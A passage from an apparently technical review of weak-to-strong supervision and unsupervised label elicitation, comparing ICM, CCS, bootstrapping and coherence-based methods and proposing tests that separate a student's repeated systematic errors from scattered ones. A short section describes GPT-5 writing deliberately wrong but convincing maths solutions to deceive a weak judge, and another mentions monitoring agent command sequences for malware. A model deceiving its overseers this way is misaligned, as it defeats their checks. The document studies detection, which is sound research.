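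An honest rule would allow at most one of these cities to be the biggest. That leaves five possible labellings, because any one answer could be true or all four could be false. A model that finds Saint Petersburg plausible could mark it true without breaking the rule. The leaked rule permits only two labellings, all true or all false. A model that knows London hosts the British government can then reject all four answers, including Saint Petersburg, without knowing anything about Russian cities.

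The leak can help even if the model identifies none of the answers as false. Four different cities can't all be the biggest, so a language model gives low probability to a prompt that marks all four true. This may lower the mutual predictability of the all-true labels enough that the correct labels score highest.

The students still answered test questions one at a time, so the leak affected them only by making their training labels more accurate. This still undermines the comparison with golden labels, because ICM's labels already contained some of the information in the golden labels. Shrivastava and colleagues kept the same rule to make their results comparable with ICM's, so their TruthfulQA scores for repaired labels have the same flaw.

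The leak probably doesn't account for all of ICM's success on TruthfulQA. When the ICM team removed the consistency rule, which also removed the leak, accuracy fell only moderately. The repaired zero-shot labels also fell short of golden labels on this dataset despite the leak.

### More data helps golden labels more

The ICM team used only about 2,000 training examples per task. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many golden-labeled examples, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 30,000. Fine-tuning on golden labels improved by about 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods improved less, and in most cases not at all.

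This changes how impressive the earlier percentages are. Suppose the gap between the untrained model and golden fine-tuning is 30 points on the small dataset, and an unsupervised method closes 95% of it, or 28.5 points. If the larger dataset raises only the golden result, by 10 points, the gap grows to 40 points and the same method closes 71% of it.

Some methods got worse with more data, falling to 50–55% accuracy within one or two epochs. In these runs, the model labelled a batch of examples, trained on them, and then labelled the next batch, so it could keep reinforcing its own mistakes. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, but the methods that used random examples or bootstrapping still did no better than they had with the small dataset.

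Shrivastava and colleagues think the extra golden labels taught the model something new, which is also how the ICM team explained its results with Claude 4 Sonnet. The ICM team still expected more data to help its own method, and wrote that the method's advantage over a small number of human labels would probably grow because unlabelled data is practically unlimited. Nobody has shown this for ICM, and Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM on the larger datasets.

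### Attempts to reproduce the search

They tried to run ICM on the smaller ones, using the ICM team's official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%.

Reporting only peak accuracy would have been unfair, because accuracy stayed high only briefly and a developer without golden labels can't tell when to stop. The ICM team confirmed that the settings matched those in the published experiments. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues that they had run into similar problems.

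The cause remains unclear. Bootstrapping could explain such a collapse, since accurate labels in the prompt help the model produce more accurate labels, and wrong labels can lead it to produce more wrong ones. However, the ICM team's own replication and the moral-judgement experiments of Alizadeh and colleagues both succeeded.

The compute ICM requires makes the problem harder to investigate. For *n* examples, ICM needs at least *n*²/2 runs of the model, or about 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. The compute for bootstrapping grows only in proportion to *n*. With up to 128 examples in the prompt, bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM took hours to label 256.

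The prompt in the official code also ended with a space, which was a small flaw. Llama usually treats a space as part of the word that follows it, so a prompt that ends in a space looks as if a number should come next. The model completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with a trailing space it continued with a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy slightly and helped more when the prompt contained random examples. ICM's published scores may therefore be a little too low, but Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't rerun it to check, so their comparison between ICM and the simple methods is not exact.

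### Coherence as a short description

The experiments show that methods that use little compute can elicit accurate labels, but they don't show why agreement between a model's answers is related to accuracy. In the theory of Qiu and colleagues, the two are linked because coherent answers have a short description.

If a pretrained model assigns probability *P* to a whole set of answers, an efficient code based on that model can store the set in about this many bits:

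*L* = −log₂ *P*

A set with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a set with probability 1/1,024 takes ten.

Their example is a model's beliefs about which sauces a person uses on burgers and fries:

| | Mayonnaise on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Other on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mayonnaise on fries** | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ketchup on fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| **Other on fries** | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

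For burgers alone, mayonnaise is the least likely answer, with a probability of 0.30, compared with 0.35 for mustard. But mayonnaise on both is the most likely combination, at 1.74 bits, compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup. A method that maximises coherence will change an answer that looks best by itself if another answer fits better with the rest.

Short descriptions matter because they limit overfitting. Suppose a developer has golden labels for *N* randomly chosen questions. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, every possible set of answers satisfies:

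|accuracy on all questions − accuracy on labelled questions| ≤ √((2*L* + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*)

With 1,000 golden labels and δ = 0.05, a set of answers that takes 20 bits to describe has an overall accuracy within 15 points of its accuracy on the labelled questions. For a set that takes 200 bits, the margin is 45 points. So if two sets of answers fit the golden labels equally well, the one with the shorter description has the better guarantee.

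The length depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, which Qiu and colleagues call the *prior*. Their main theorem supports using the prior with the smallest KL divergence from the process that generates the right answers. In practice, they treat a pretrained model as this prior.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only when the failure probability δ is extremely small, because it requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the description length. If the answers take 200 bits and "much larger" means ten times, δ is 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰. At that δ, the accuracy bound is zero or negative with fewer than 4,000 golden labels, so it guarantees no accuracy.

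Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method their theorem favours may not give the best results, because the theorem only identifies the prior that maximises a lower bound on accuracy. They point out that anyone could subtract something from a valid bound and call a method optimal for the new bound. They did not compare coherence with other ways of preventing overfitting.

ICM also has no golden labels, so *N* is zero and the bound doesn't apply. To cover this case, Qiu and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model has already learned from its training data, so maximising coherence alone has much the same effect as fitting golden labels while preferring short descriptions. They call this a conjecture and support it with a heuristic argument. The conjecture requires a suitable number of unlabelled questions. If the questions are about a narrow subject that pretraining hardly covered,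 the model's answers can outweigh the little relevant evidence it learned from.

### Testing coherence on open-ended answers

Qiu and colleagues tested coherence as a training-free way to improve answers to GSM8K problems. Unlike ICM, their method handles free-form answers. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answers 100 questions, then keeps a random share of its answers as examples and answers the remaining questions again. This repeats for 40 rounds. They ran the experiment 100 times for each setting:

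| Share of answers kept each round | Starting accuracy | Final accuracy | Average of each run's best round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24.9% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| 45% | 24.9% | 33.6% | 41.6% |
| 65% | 24.9% | 31.9% | 38.4% |
| 85% | 24.9% | 27.7% | 34.6% |

Accuracy rose in every setting. On 200 held-out questions, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%, so the model wasn't only fitting its own set of answers. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model under different conditions, which suggests the method brought out an existing ability.

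The drop of about ten points after the peak in the last column overstates the decline in accuracy. With 100 questions, chance alone moves a score by several points, and the best score from 40 rounds will include some good luck. Picking the best round also requires golden labels.

Keeping the fewest answers each round worked best, although in theory keeping more brings the method closer to true coherence maximisation. This may be because keeping fewer lets the method generate new answers faster. Keeping 25% produces 3,000 new answers over 40 rounds, compared with only 600 when keeping 85%. In preliminary runs, the method sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of answers. To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues drew about half of the new answers without using the latest examples, which limits how far the model can follow its own output.

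Another experiment shows how coherence can change answers when none is more correct than another. Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly answered 16 questions, 12 about science and 4 about emotional problems. Over 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers took on the style of the emotional ones, even though there were three times as many scientific answers. An explanation of photosynthesis became "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike, but the explanation was no better. Qiu and colleagues describe the example as lightly cherry-picked, and two other set-ups gave similar but less consistent results.

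### Coherence as a sign of honesty

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether coherence can expose deception that a weak judge would miss. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related maths problems, and others meant to be wrong but convincing. The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, which is far too small to follow the mathematics.

When the researchers added up the probabilities that the judge gave to the individual solutions, the deceptive ones scored higher. They then measured how much more probable the solutions became when the judge saw them together:

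score = log *P*(all the solutions together) − sum of log *P*(each solution alone)

The honest solutions did better on this score. Qiu and colleagues explain that a deceptive solution has to leave out true statements that would expose it, so it fits less well with related work. They also argue that being plausible across many related contexts is equivalent to being truthful.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. GPT-5 was asked to make convincing mistakes but wasn't asked to make them agree with each other, so many of them probably followed no common pattern. A systematic error would make related solutions easier to predict from one another, as the whale myth does. The researchers caution that the result may not apply to deception that arises naturally or through training.

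### When the truth is harder to compress

The most coherent answers are true only if the truth takes fewer bits under the prior than the alternatives. Under the student's beliefs in the whale example, the truth takes 0.03 bits and the myth takes 5.5, so maximising coherence selects the truth. If those beliefs were reversed, it would select the myth by the same margin.

Qiu and colleagues recognise this danger, but reply that most conspiracy theories conflict with something a pretrained model has learned, which makes them less coherent than the truth. They also argue that people have usually exposed false ideologies when new observations or ideas didn't fit them. The first argument is a reasonable defence against isolated falsehoods, but not against a myth that fills the training text. The second is weaker for ICM, which searches over a fixed set of questions and makes no new observations.

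One proposed condition for success is that the true answers have a shorter description than the average set of answers drawn from the model. But meeting this condition doesn't guarantee that a search for the most coherent answers will choose the true ones. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability to a myth and 12.5% to the truth, and divides the remaining 37.5% equally among 1,024 other sets of answers. The average description takes about 5.2 bits and the truth takes 3, so the condition holds. But the myth takes only 1 bit, so the search would choose it.

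The choice of model can change these lengths. Qiu and colleagues measured the coherence of eight chatbots' answers under different versions of Qwen3 and compared it with the chatbots' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. With larger Qwen models, coherence under the pretrained versions tracked the ratings more closely. The versions trained on human preferences improved least with size, and those trained to reason fell in between. This fits the idea that pretrained models make better priors, though eight chatbots are a small sample, and votes reflect what people like as well as what is true.

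The benchmarks used to test ICM and the simpler methods avoid most of these difficulties. Their training sets are roughly balanced, and no false feature is more prominent to the model than the right answer. Canavan and colleagues argue that such datasets make the methods look better than they are, and they built harder ones.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller, well-understood model as the prior for training a larger one, so that the larger model inherits its factual knowledge. A weak model would then be supervising a strong one again. If the small model labeled whales as fish with high confidence, encoding the truth would take 5.5 bits instead of 0.03, and the larger model would need strong evidence from elsewhere to overcome the difference.

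## Testing whether the student follows the truth or the supervisor

A student can become more accurate than its supervisor and still label whales as fish. Accuracy and PGR don't reveal this because they weight every corrected mistake equally.

In a hypothetical yes-or-no test of 1,000 items, the supervisor makes 200 mistakes, of which 120 are systematic and 80 are scattered. A student trained only on the weak labels repeats 160 of these mistakes, and a student trained with an added consistency loss repeats 128. Neither student makes any new mistakes. A model trained on golden labels is right 95% of the time.

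| | Weak labels only | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 87.2% |
| PGR | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Systematic errors repeated | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Scattered errors repeated | 40 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

The consistency loss raises PGR from 4/15 to 7.2/15, but the student still makes every one of the supervisor's systematic errors. It has learned a more consistent version of the supervisor's answers, so reporting only the PGR increase would overstate the progress.

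### Measuring imitation

A more informative measure is the *repeat rate*, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student also makes. It is 80% for the first student and 64% for the second. All of the improvement is on scattered errors, where the repeat rate falls from 50% to 10%. The rate for systematic errors stays at 100%.

Another measure is accuracy on the items where the supervisor's belief, meaning the answer it gives to most wordings of a question, is wrong. A scattered mistake on one wording usually leaves the belief correct, so these items are mainly systematic errors. If they are exactly the 120 systematic errors, both students score 0%, whereas guessing would score 50%.

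If the student gives scores instead of verdicts, testers can compute AUROC on the same items, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means the scores follow the truth, and 0 means they follow the supervisor.

These measures can be less precise than they look, because many items may test the same misconception. If a student corrects none of 120 independent errors, its true correction rate is probably below 2.5%. But if the 120 errors come from six misconceptions with 20 questions each, the effective sample size is closer to six than to 120, and correcting one misconception would lower the repeat rate by 17 percentage points.

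### Sorting the supervisor's mistakes

To separate systematic errors from scattered ones, a tester needs to ask the supervisor each question in several wordings. An error counts as systematic if the supervisor is wrong every time. Two wordings are too few because a supervisor that is guessing and gets the first wrong has a 50% chance of getting the second wrong too, so half of these scattered errors would look systematic. With five wordings, the share falls to 1 in 16. The tester should also include negations and related claims, since the supervisor can give the same answer to every wording and still contradict that answer elsewhere.

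Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, made a similar split for language models. They took a model's most likely answer to each question and randomly sampled 15 more. If the answer was wrong and all the samples had the same meaning, they called the error *self-consistent*. This is a looser test than rewording the question, because some of these errors might disappear if the wording changed.

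Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If weak supervisors follow the same trend, a better supervisor will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will be self-consistent, and a consistency loss can't correct those.

Self-consistent errors are also harder to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector that measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on the model's activations with golden labels did better, at 0.92 and 0.79. Adding a probe on a second model's activations raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors to 0.87.

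The second model helps because different models often make different systematic errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Comparing two supervisors can therefore uncover many systematic errors, but not those they share. Li and Cai express this limit algebraically. If two supervisors' answers are the truth plus errors *e*₁ and *e*₂, subtracting one from the other leaves *e*₁ − *e*₂, so any error common to both cancels out.

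### Agreement with the supervisor

Burns and colleagues measured imitation in 2023 by counting how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. For yes-or-no questions, two identities help to interpret this figure, with everything expressed as a share of all items:

agreement − supervisor accuracy = repeated mistakes − new mistakes

student accuracy − supervisor accuracy = corrected mistakes − new mistakes

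In the example, the student trained only on weak labels agrees with its supervisor on 96% of items. The 16-point gap between this agreement rate and the supervisor's accuracy corresponds to the 160 repeated mistakes.

With plain fine-tuning, the student's agreement with the supervisor was high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This held for language tasks, chess and reward modelling, and for every model size. On the yes-or-no tasks, agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means that the student copied more mistakes than it added.

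The auxiliary confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor on the language tasks, mainly on items where the supervisor was wrong. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, meaning the student matched the truth more often than it matched the labels it was trained on. By the two identities, this can happen only if the student repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

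But Burns and colleagues split agreement only by whether the supervisor was right or wrong. A drop in agreement could come entirely from correcting scattered errors, as in the example, where the consistency loss reduces agreement from 96% to 92.8% without correcting any systematic errors.

The team also kept the labels' accuracy fixed while changing which labels were wrong. For example, they flipped the labels on the shortest prompts, or the labels that a model trained on ground-truth labels was least sure of. The student's performance varied widely between these versions, so a fair test needs more than one kind of error.

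### Models trained to have a false believer inside them

In the "quirky" models that EleutherAI used to test VINC-S, the truth and a false belief are both known and easy to tell apart. Mallen and colleagues made 96 of these models by fine-tuning eight pretrained models on each of 12 yes-or-no datasets. Each one answers correctly for Alice and follows a false rule for Bob. (This Alice is unrelated to the one whose opinions misled CCS probes in 2023.)

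| Question | When Bob says yes |
|---|---|
| Is this city the capital of its region? | It is the region's most populous city |
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit is one too high |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | The answer appears in the accompanying passage |

Bob's rule about capitals is the same kind of mistake as thinking Sydney is the capital of Australia, so his answers would incur no negation, paraphrase or exclusivity penalties.

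The researchers trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. To see whose answers a probe matched, they measured AUROC on the questions where the two disagreed. Probes in the middle layers mostly still predicted the true answer even when the model's output matched Bob's, while probes in later layers sometimes predicted Bob's answer. The best method recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the training questions were easy and the test questions hard.

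Those probes learned from golden labels. CCS and the PCA method each recovered 54% in the harder test when they trained only on Alice's easy questions. When they trained on unlabelled questions of every difficulty from both characters, which is how people would normally use an unsupervised method because it needs no trusted subset, CCS recovered 15% and PCA 36%. The drop may not be entirely due to Bob, because the larger set also added harder questions. Still, a consistency loss could have the same problem if its unlabelled data contains signs of the supervisor's viewpoint.

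The same experiments provide some support for consistency. CCS and PCA probes rarely switched to Bob's answers, and those that did well on Alice's questions usually did well on Bob's too. Probes trained with labels were more accurate on average, but their performance on Alice's questions was a less reliable predictor of their performance on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues suggest that a method that learns from labels but, like CCS, favors context-independent answers might be both accurate and predictable. EleutherAI's VINC-S later combined labels with consistency terms on the same benchmark, with little benefit.

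Prompt wording also mattered a lot. With Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when every question used the same template, and none of it when the questions used a mixture of ten or more. Ending each of the varied prompts with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised recovery to 52%. A developer who generates paraphrases for a consistency loss may want to end them all with the same question.

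Quirky models are easier to test than a real student. Mallen and colleagues trained them on golden labels in Alice's prompts, which probably made the truth more salient. A student with a weak supervisor has only what it learned about the truth in pretraining. These experiments also tested probes that read a model's knowledge, and a probe can find the truth in a student that still answers as Bob would.

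Ordinary models may also represent other people's beliefs separately from the truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that a probe for what people believed in a past era was nearly orthogonal to a truth probe, so the two detect almost unrelated directions in the activations. According to the paper, truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Testers should therefore check the student's answers against golden labels and treat a probe as supporting evidence.

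### What happens when the truth is not the most salient feature

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published tests of unsupervised methods on data that resembles the situations where developers would need such methods. They also tested *easy-to-hard* methods, which learn from golden labels on a simple task and apply the result to a difficult one. In their tests, the simple task was judging which of two numbers is larger.

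They tested about a dozen methods on Llama 3.1 models, including prompts with random examples, CCS and PCA probes, and bootstrapping as a less compute-intensive substitute for ICM. When a probe's sign was ambiguous, they used golden labels to choose the better sign, so the results somewhat favor the unsupervised methods.

**A professor's opinion.** For each GSM8K maths problem, the model saw a right and a wrong solution and had to say which was more correct. The researchers then gave one of the two, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature:

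| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor gave this answer | A drop of more than 10 points |
| The solution has extra exclamation and question marks | Within 5 points of the original |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points of the original |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features. It is also the closest to a supervisor's belief.

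A 10-point drop in average accuracy can hide a much larger gap between problems where the professor is right and problems where the professor is wrong. Suppose a method that is normally right 85% of the time copies the professor's answer on a fraction *f* of problems and works as usual on the rest. The professor is right half the time, so accuracy falls by 0.35*f*, and a 10-point drop means *f* is about 29%. The method would then be right about 89% of the time when the professor is right and 61% when the professor is wrong. Reporting these two accuracies separately shows the imitation directly.

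The LIAR dataset contains political statements that the website PolitiFact has fact-checked. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. With a prompt about whether it was factually correct, almost every method's answers still matched the leaning labels better. The only exceptions were ensembles of many PCA probes.

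The same thing happened with online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, nearly all the methods matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexually explicit content, or better. This time bootstrapped prompting was the exception, and the PCA ensembles failed. A developer without golden labels could not have known which method to trust on which dataset.

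A model with little knowledge of PolitiFact's claims would also do badly on factual correctness, so wrong answers don't all come from political leaning being more salient. A probe trained on golden labels gives a reference point for how much of the truth the method could have found.

### Rare failures and questions without answers

Canavan and colleagues also varied the share of correct examples. This matters because a developer looking for malicious code may have thousands of safe examples and hardly any malicious ones.

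CCS's normalisation step creates a weakness here. If every solution in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting each group's average may also remove the signal for truth. On GSM8K, CCS and PCA did much worse when every training solution was correct. But when every solution was wrong, they did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers because the normalisation argument applies to that case too.

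A more realistic dataset, Ctrl-Z, has sequences of ten computer commands, and some of the sequences download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that trained on them scored above 0.75 AUROC. The easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use them, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Even these scores may be too high, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe could have gained some accuracy by detecting that model's style.

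The researchers suggest using a weak classifier to rebalance such a dataset. A weak supervisor could do this, but at 80% accuracy it would leave the data highly imbalanced. Given 10,000 sequences, 100 of them malicious, it would flag 80 malicious sequences and 1,980 safe ones, so under 4% of the flagged set would be malicious. This imbalance is also a problem for weak-to-strong training, since Burns and colleagues got negative results from their confidence losses on highly imbalanced data.

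Canavan and colleagues also put a number on the overconfidence that they found in their mix of maths solutions and political value claims. Weighting the two halves equally, they calculated:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

This measure is 100% if the political scores all sit in the middle of the maths scores, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. It was below 60% for all the unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. When the political and maths scores have the same average, a value below 60% means that the political scores varied at least two-thirds as much as the maths scores.

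The methods failed in different ways. CCS learned to separate maths from politics rather than correct answers from incorrect ones. Bootstrapped prompting did well on maths but classified every politically liberal answer as correct. That labelling is consistent and easy to predict, so a method that rewards coherence doesn't penalise it.

### Combining several probes or adding easy labels

One of the two remedies the team tried was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least some tracked the truth. In the version without labels, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the running total on more than half of the examples. Combining probes this way can average out mistakes that differ between them, but it reinforces mistakes that most of them share.

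The other remedy used the easy labelled task to exclude irrelevant features. One method trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task plus an ordinary label loss for the number comparisons. Another weighted each probe in an ensemble by its score on the easy task, so that a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 received about 55 times the weight of one at chance.

Both remedies sometimes helped, as the PCA ensembles did on LIAR, but neither was reliable. Using the normalisation from the Cluster-norm paper instead made no appreciable difference when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

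The CCS probe with easy labels resembles a consistency loss combined with weak labels, but its labels are correct and come from another task. A weak supervisor's labels are wrong more often, but they concern the task the developer cares about, which could be an advantage on LIAR. If a supervisor labels about 70% of claims correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to politics, political leaning will match its labels only half the time, and training would discourage the student from using political leaning. If the supervisor instead labels claims as true whenever they come from the side it favors, training would teach the student to follow political leaning.

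### Evidence from fine-tuned students

These experiments don't show whether a fine-tuned student would follow the truth or the supervisor. Canavan and colleagues state that they did not test any fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. They also leave out consistency properties more sophisticated than those behind CCS and bootstrapping. This is the study's most important gap for anyone who wants to add consistency losses to weak-label training.

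*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) provides related evidence from image models whose supervisors rely on a misleading cue. For example, cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a supervisor that has seen few exceptions may classify the animal by the background.

The theory models fine-tuning as linear regression and compares the share of exceptions in the supervisor's training data with their share in the student's data. If the shares are equal, the student beats its supervisor once it has enough weakly labelled examples. If they differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and the student may do no better than its supervisor even with unlimited data. Experiments on several image datasets supported this.

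Their remedy is to train the student again on the examples it is most confident about. This improved results across ten supervisor-student pairs. The method includes no consistency loss, though, and would presumably not help if the student were most confident about the mistakes it had copied.

*Trust Functions*, which appeared a few months after Canavan and colleagues' paper, trains a small network to identify which weak labels to trust from a model's activations. It targets cases where the data changes between training and use, when confidently wrong labels can be especially harmful. A method like this could remove systematic errors that agreement between answers cannot reveal. Testing this requires the same breakdown by error type, because overall accuracy would not show whether those errors had been removed.

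### A test for the combined method

Testing a student trained on both weak labels and consistency losses requires a task with golden labels that whoever trains the student can't see. Capital cities would work well. The supervisor could follow a systematic rule, such as Bob's rule that the largest city is the capital, in enough regions to make 12% of its answers wrong. Flipping individual labels at random would then make another 8% wrong.

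Each question should appear in at least five wordings, along with its negation and versions that name rival cities, and the supervisor should label each version separately. The experimenter should check that the supervisor's systematic errors break none of the rules in the consistency loss. All the questions about one region should go in either the training set or the test set, so that the student can't memorise the answers.

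Invented errors may be unusually easy or hard to imitate, so the test should also include a real supervisor, such as a small model or a group of people. The wordings method can then sort the supervisor's errors. Using people makes the test harder, because the student learned a lot about what people believe during pretraining.

Several changes to the training could raise accuracy without any help from logical consistency. Each run in the table allows for one of these explanations or provides a reference point:

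| Training run | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| Weak labels only | The total effect of the added terms |
| Weak labels on all the wordings, with no penalty | The effect of seeing more text |
| The supervisor's majority answer for each question | The effect of pooling labels |
| Weak labels moved slightly towards 0.5 | The effect of less extreme targets |
| Weak labels with the auxiliary confidence loss | The effect of relying on the student's prior |
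| Consistency terms without weak labels | The supervisor's contribution |
| Golden labels, with and without consistency terms | The ceiling, and any damage from faulty pairs |

One test is to repeat the main runs with two more supervisors of the same accuracy, one with only scattered errors and one with only systematic errors. If the consistency loss does not help with scattered errors, something is probably wrong with the implementation. If the loss corrects systematic errors, the student must be drawing on knowledge from pretraining, since the supervisor's labels contain no contradiction to resolve.

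The next step is to run harder versions of the test. One version states the supervisor's opinion in the prompt and compares the student's accuracy when that opinion is right and when it is wrong. Another uses a set of claims of which 99% are true. Mixing in some value claims also tests whether the student is suitably unsure about them.

### Choosing settings before seeing the answers

Researchers should fix the loss weights, prompts and stopping point before looking at golden labels for the test task. They can, for example, choose these settings on other tasks with a different systematic rule. The results then show how the method would perform for a developer who doesn't know what mistakes to expect. Running the method again with settings chosen from golden labels shows how much this restriction lowers accuracy.

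Another way is to use a small number of golden labels, which Li and Cai call *anchors*. For the linear students they analyse, the number of anchors needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many relevant directions the unlabelled data leaves undetermined, not on the size of the student's representation. For a fair test, every run should have the same anchors, and one run should train only on them.

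Using the anchors on items where the student and the supervisor disagree is a good way to find new mistakes and corrections, but it can't find repeated errors, because the two agree on those. In the example at the start of this section, the consistency-trained student and its supervisor agree on 928 items and are both wrong on 128 of them. A random sample of 100 of the 928 would contain about 14 shared mistakes. Checking the other wordings of those questions would show which of the mistakes are systematic.

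### Reporting the results by error type

The results for each run should show how many of the supervisor's systematic and scattered errors the student repeated, how many new errors it made, and how many separate misconceptions lie behind the systematic errors. They should also count mistakes on related claims that the supervisor never labelled, because a negation penalty can spread a wrong label to them. They should cover every random seed, since the best run may be due to luck.

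These counts can distinguish students that PGR ranks as equal. All three students below have 87.2% accuracy and a PGR of 0.48:

| Student | Systematic errors repeated | Scattered errors repeated | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 of 120 | 8 of 80 | 0 |
| B | 48 of 120 | 80 of 80 | 0 |
| C | 60 of 120 | 8 of 80 | 60 |

Student A has only cleaned up the supervisor's answers, and a majority vote over several wordings could have achieved much the same. Student B has corrected most of the misconceptions, and voting over its own answers might remove many of the scattered errors that remain. Student C follows the supervisor less but has replaced half of the systematic errors with the same number of new ones. Before using it, a developer would want to know whether the new errors come from faulty negations and paraphrases, which can be fixed, or from the student's own false beliefs.
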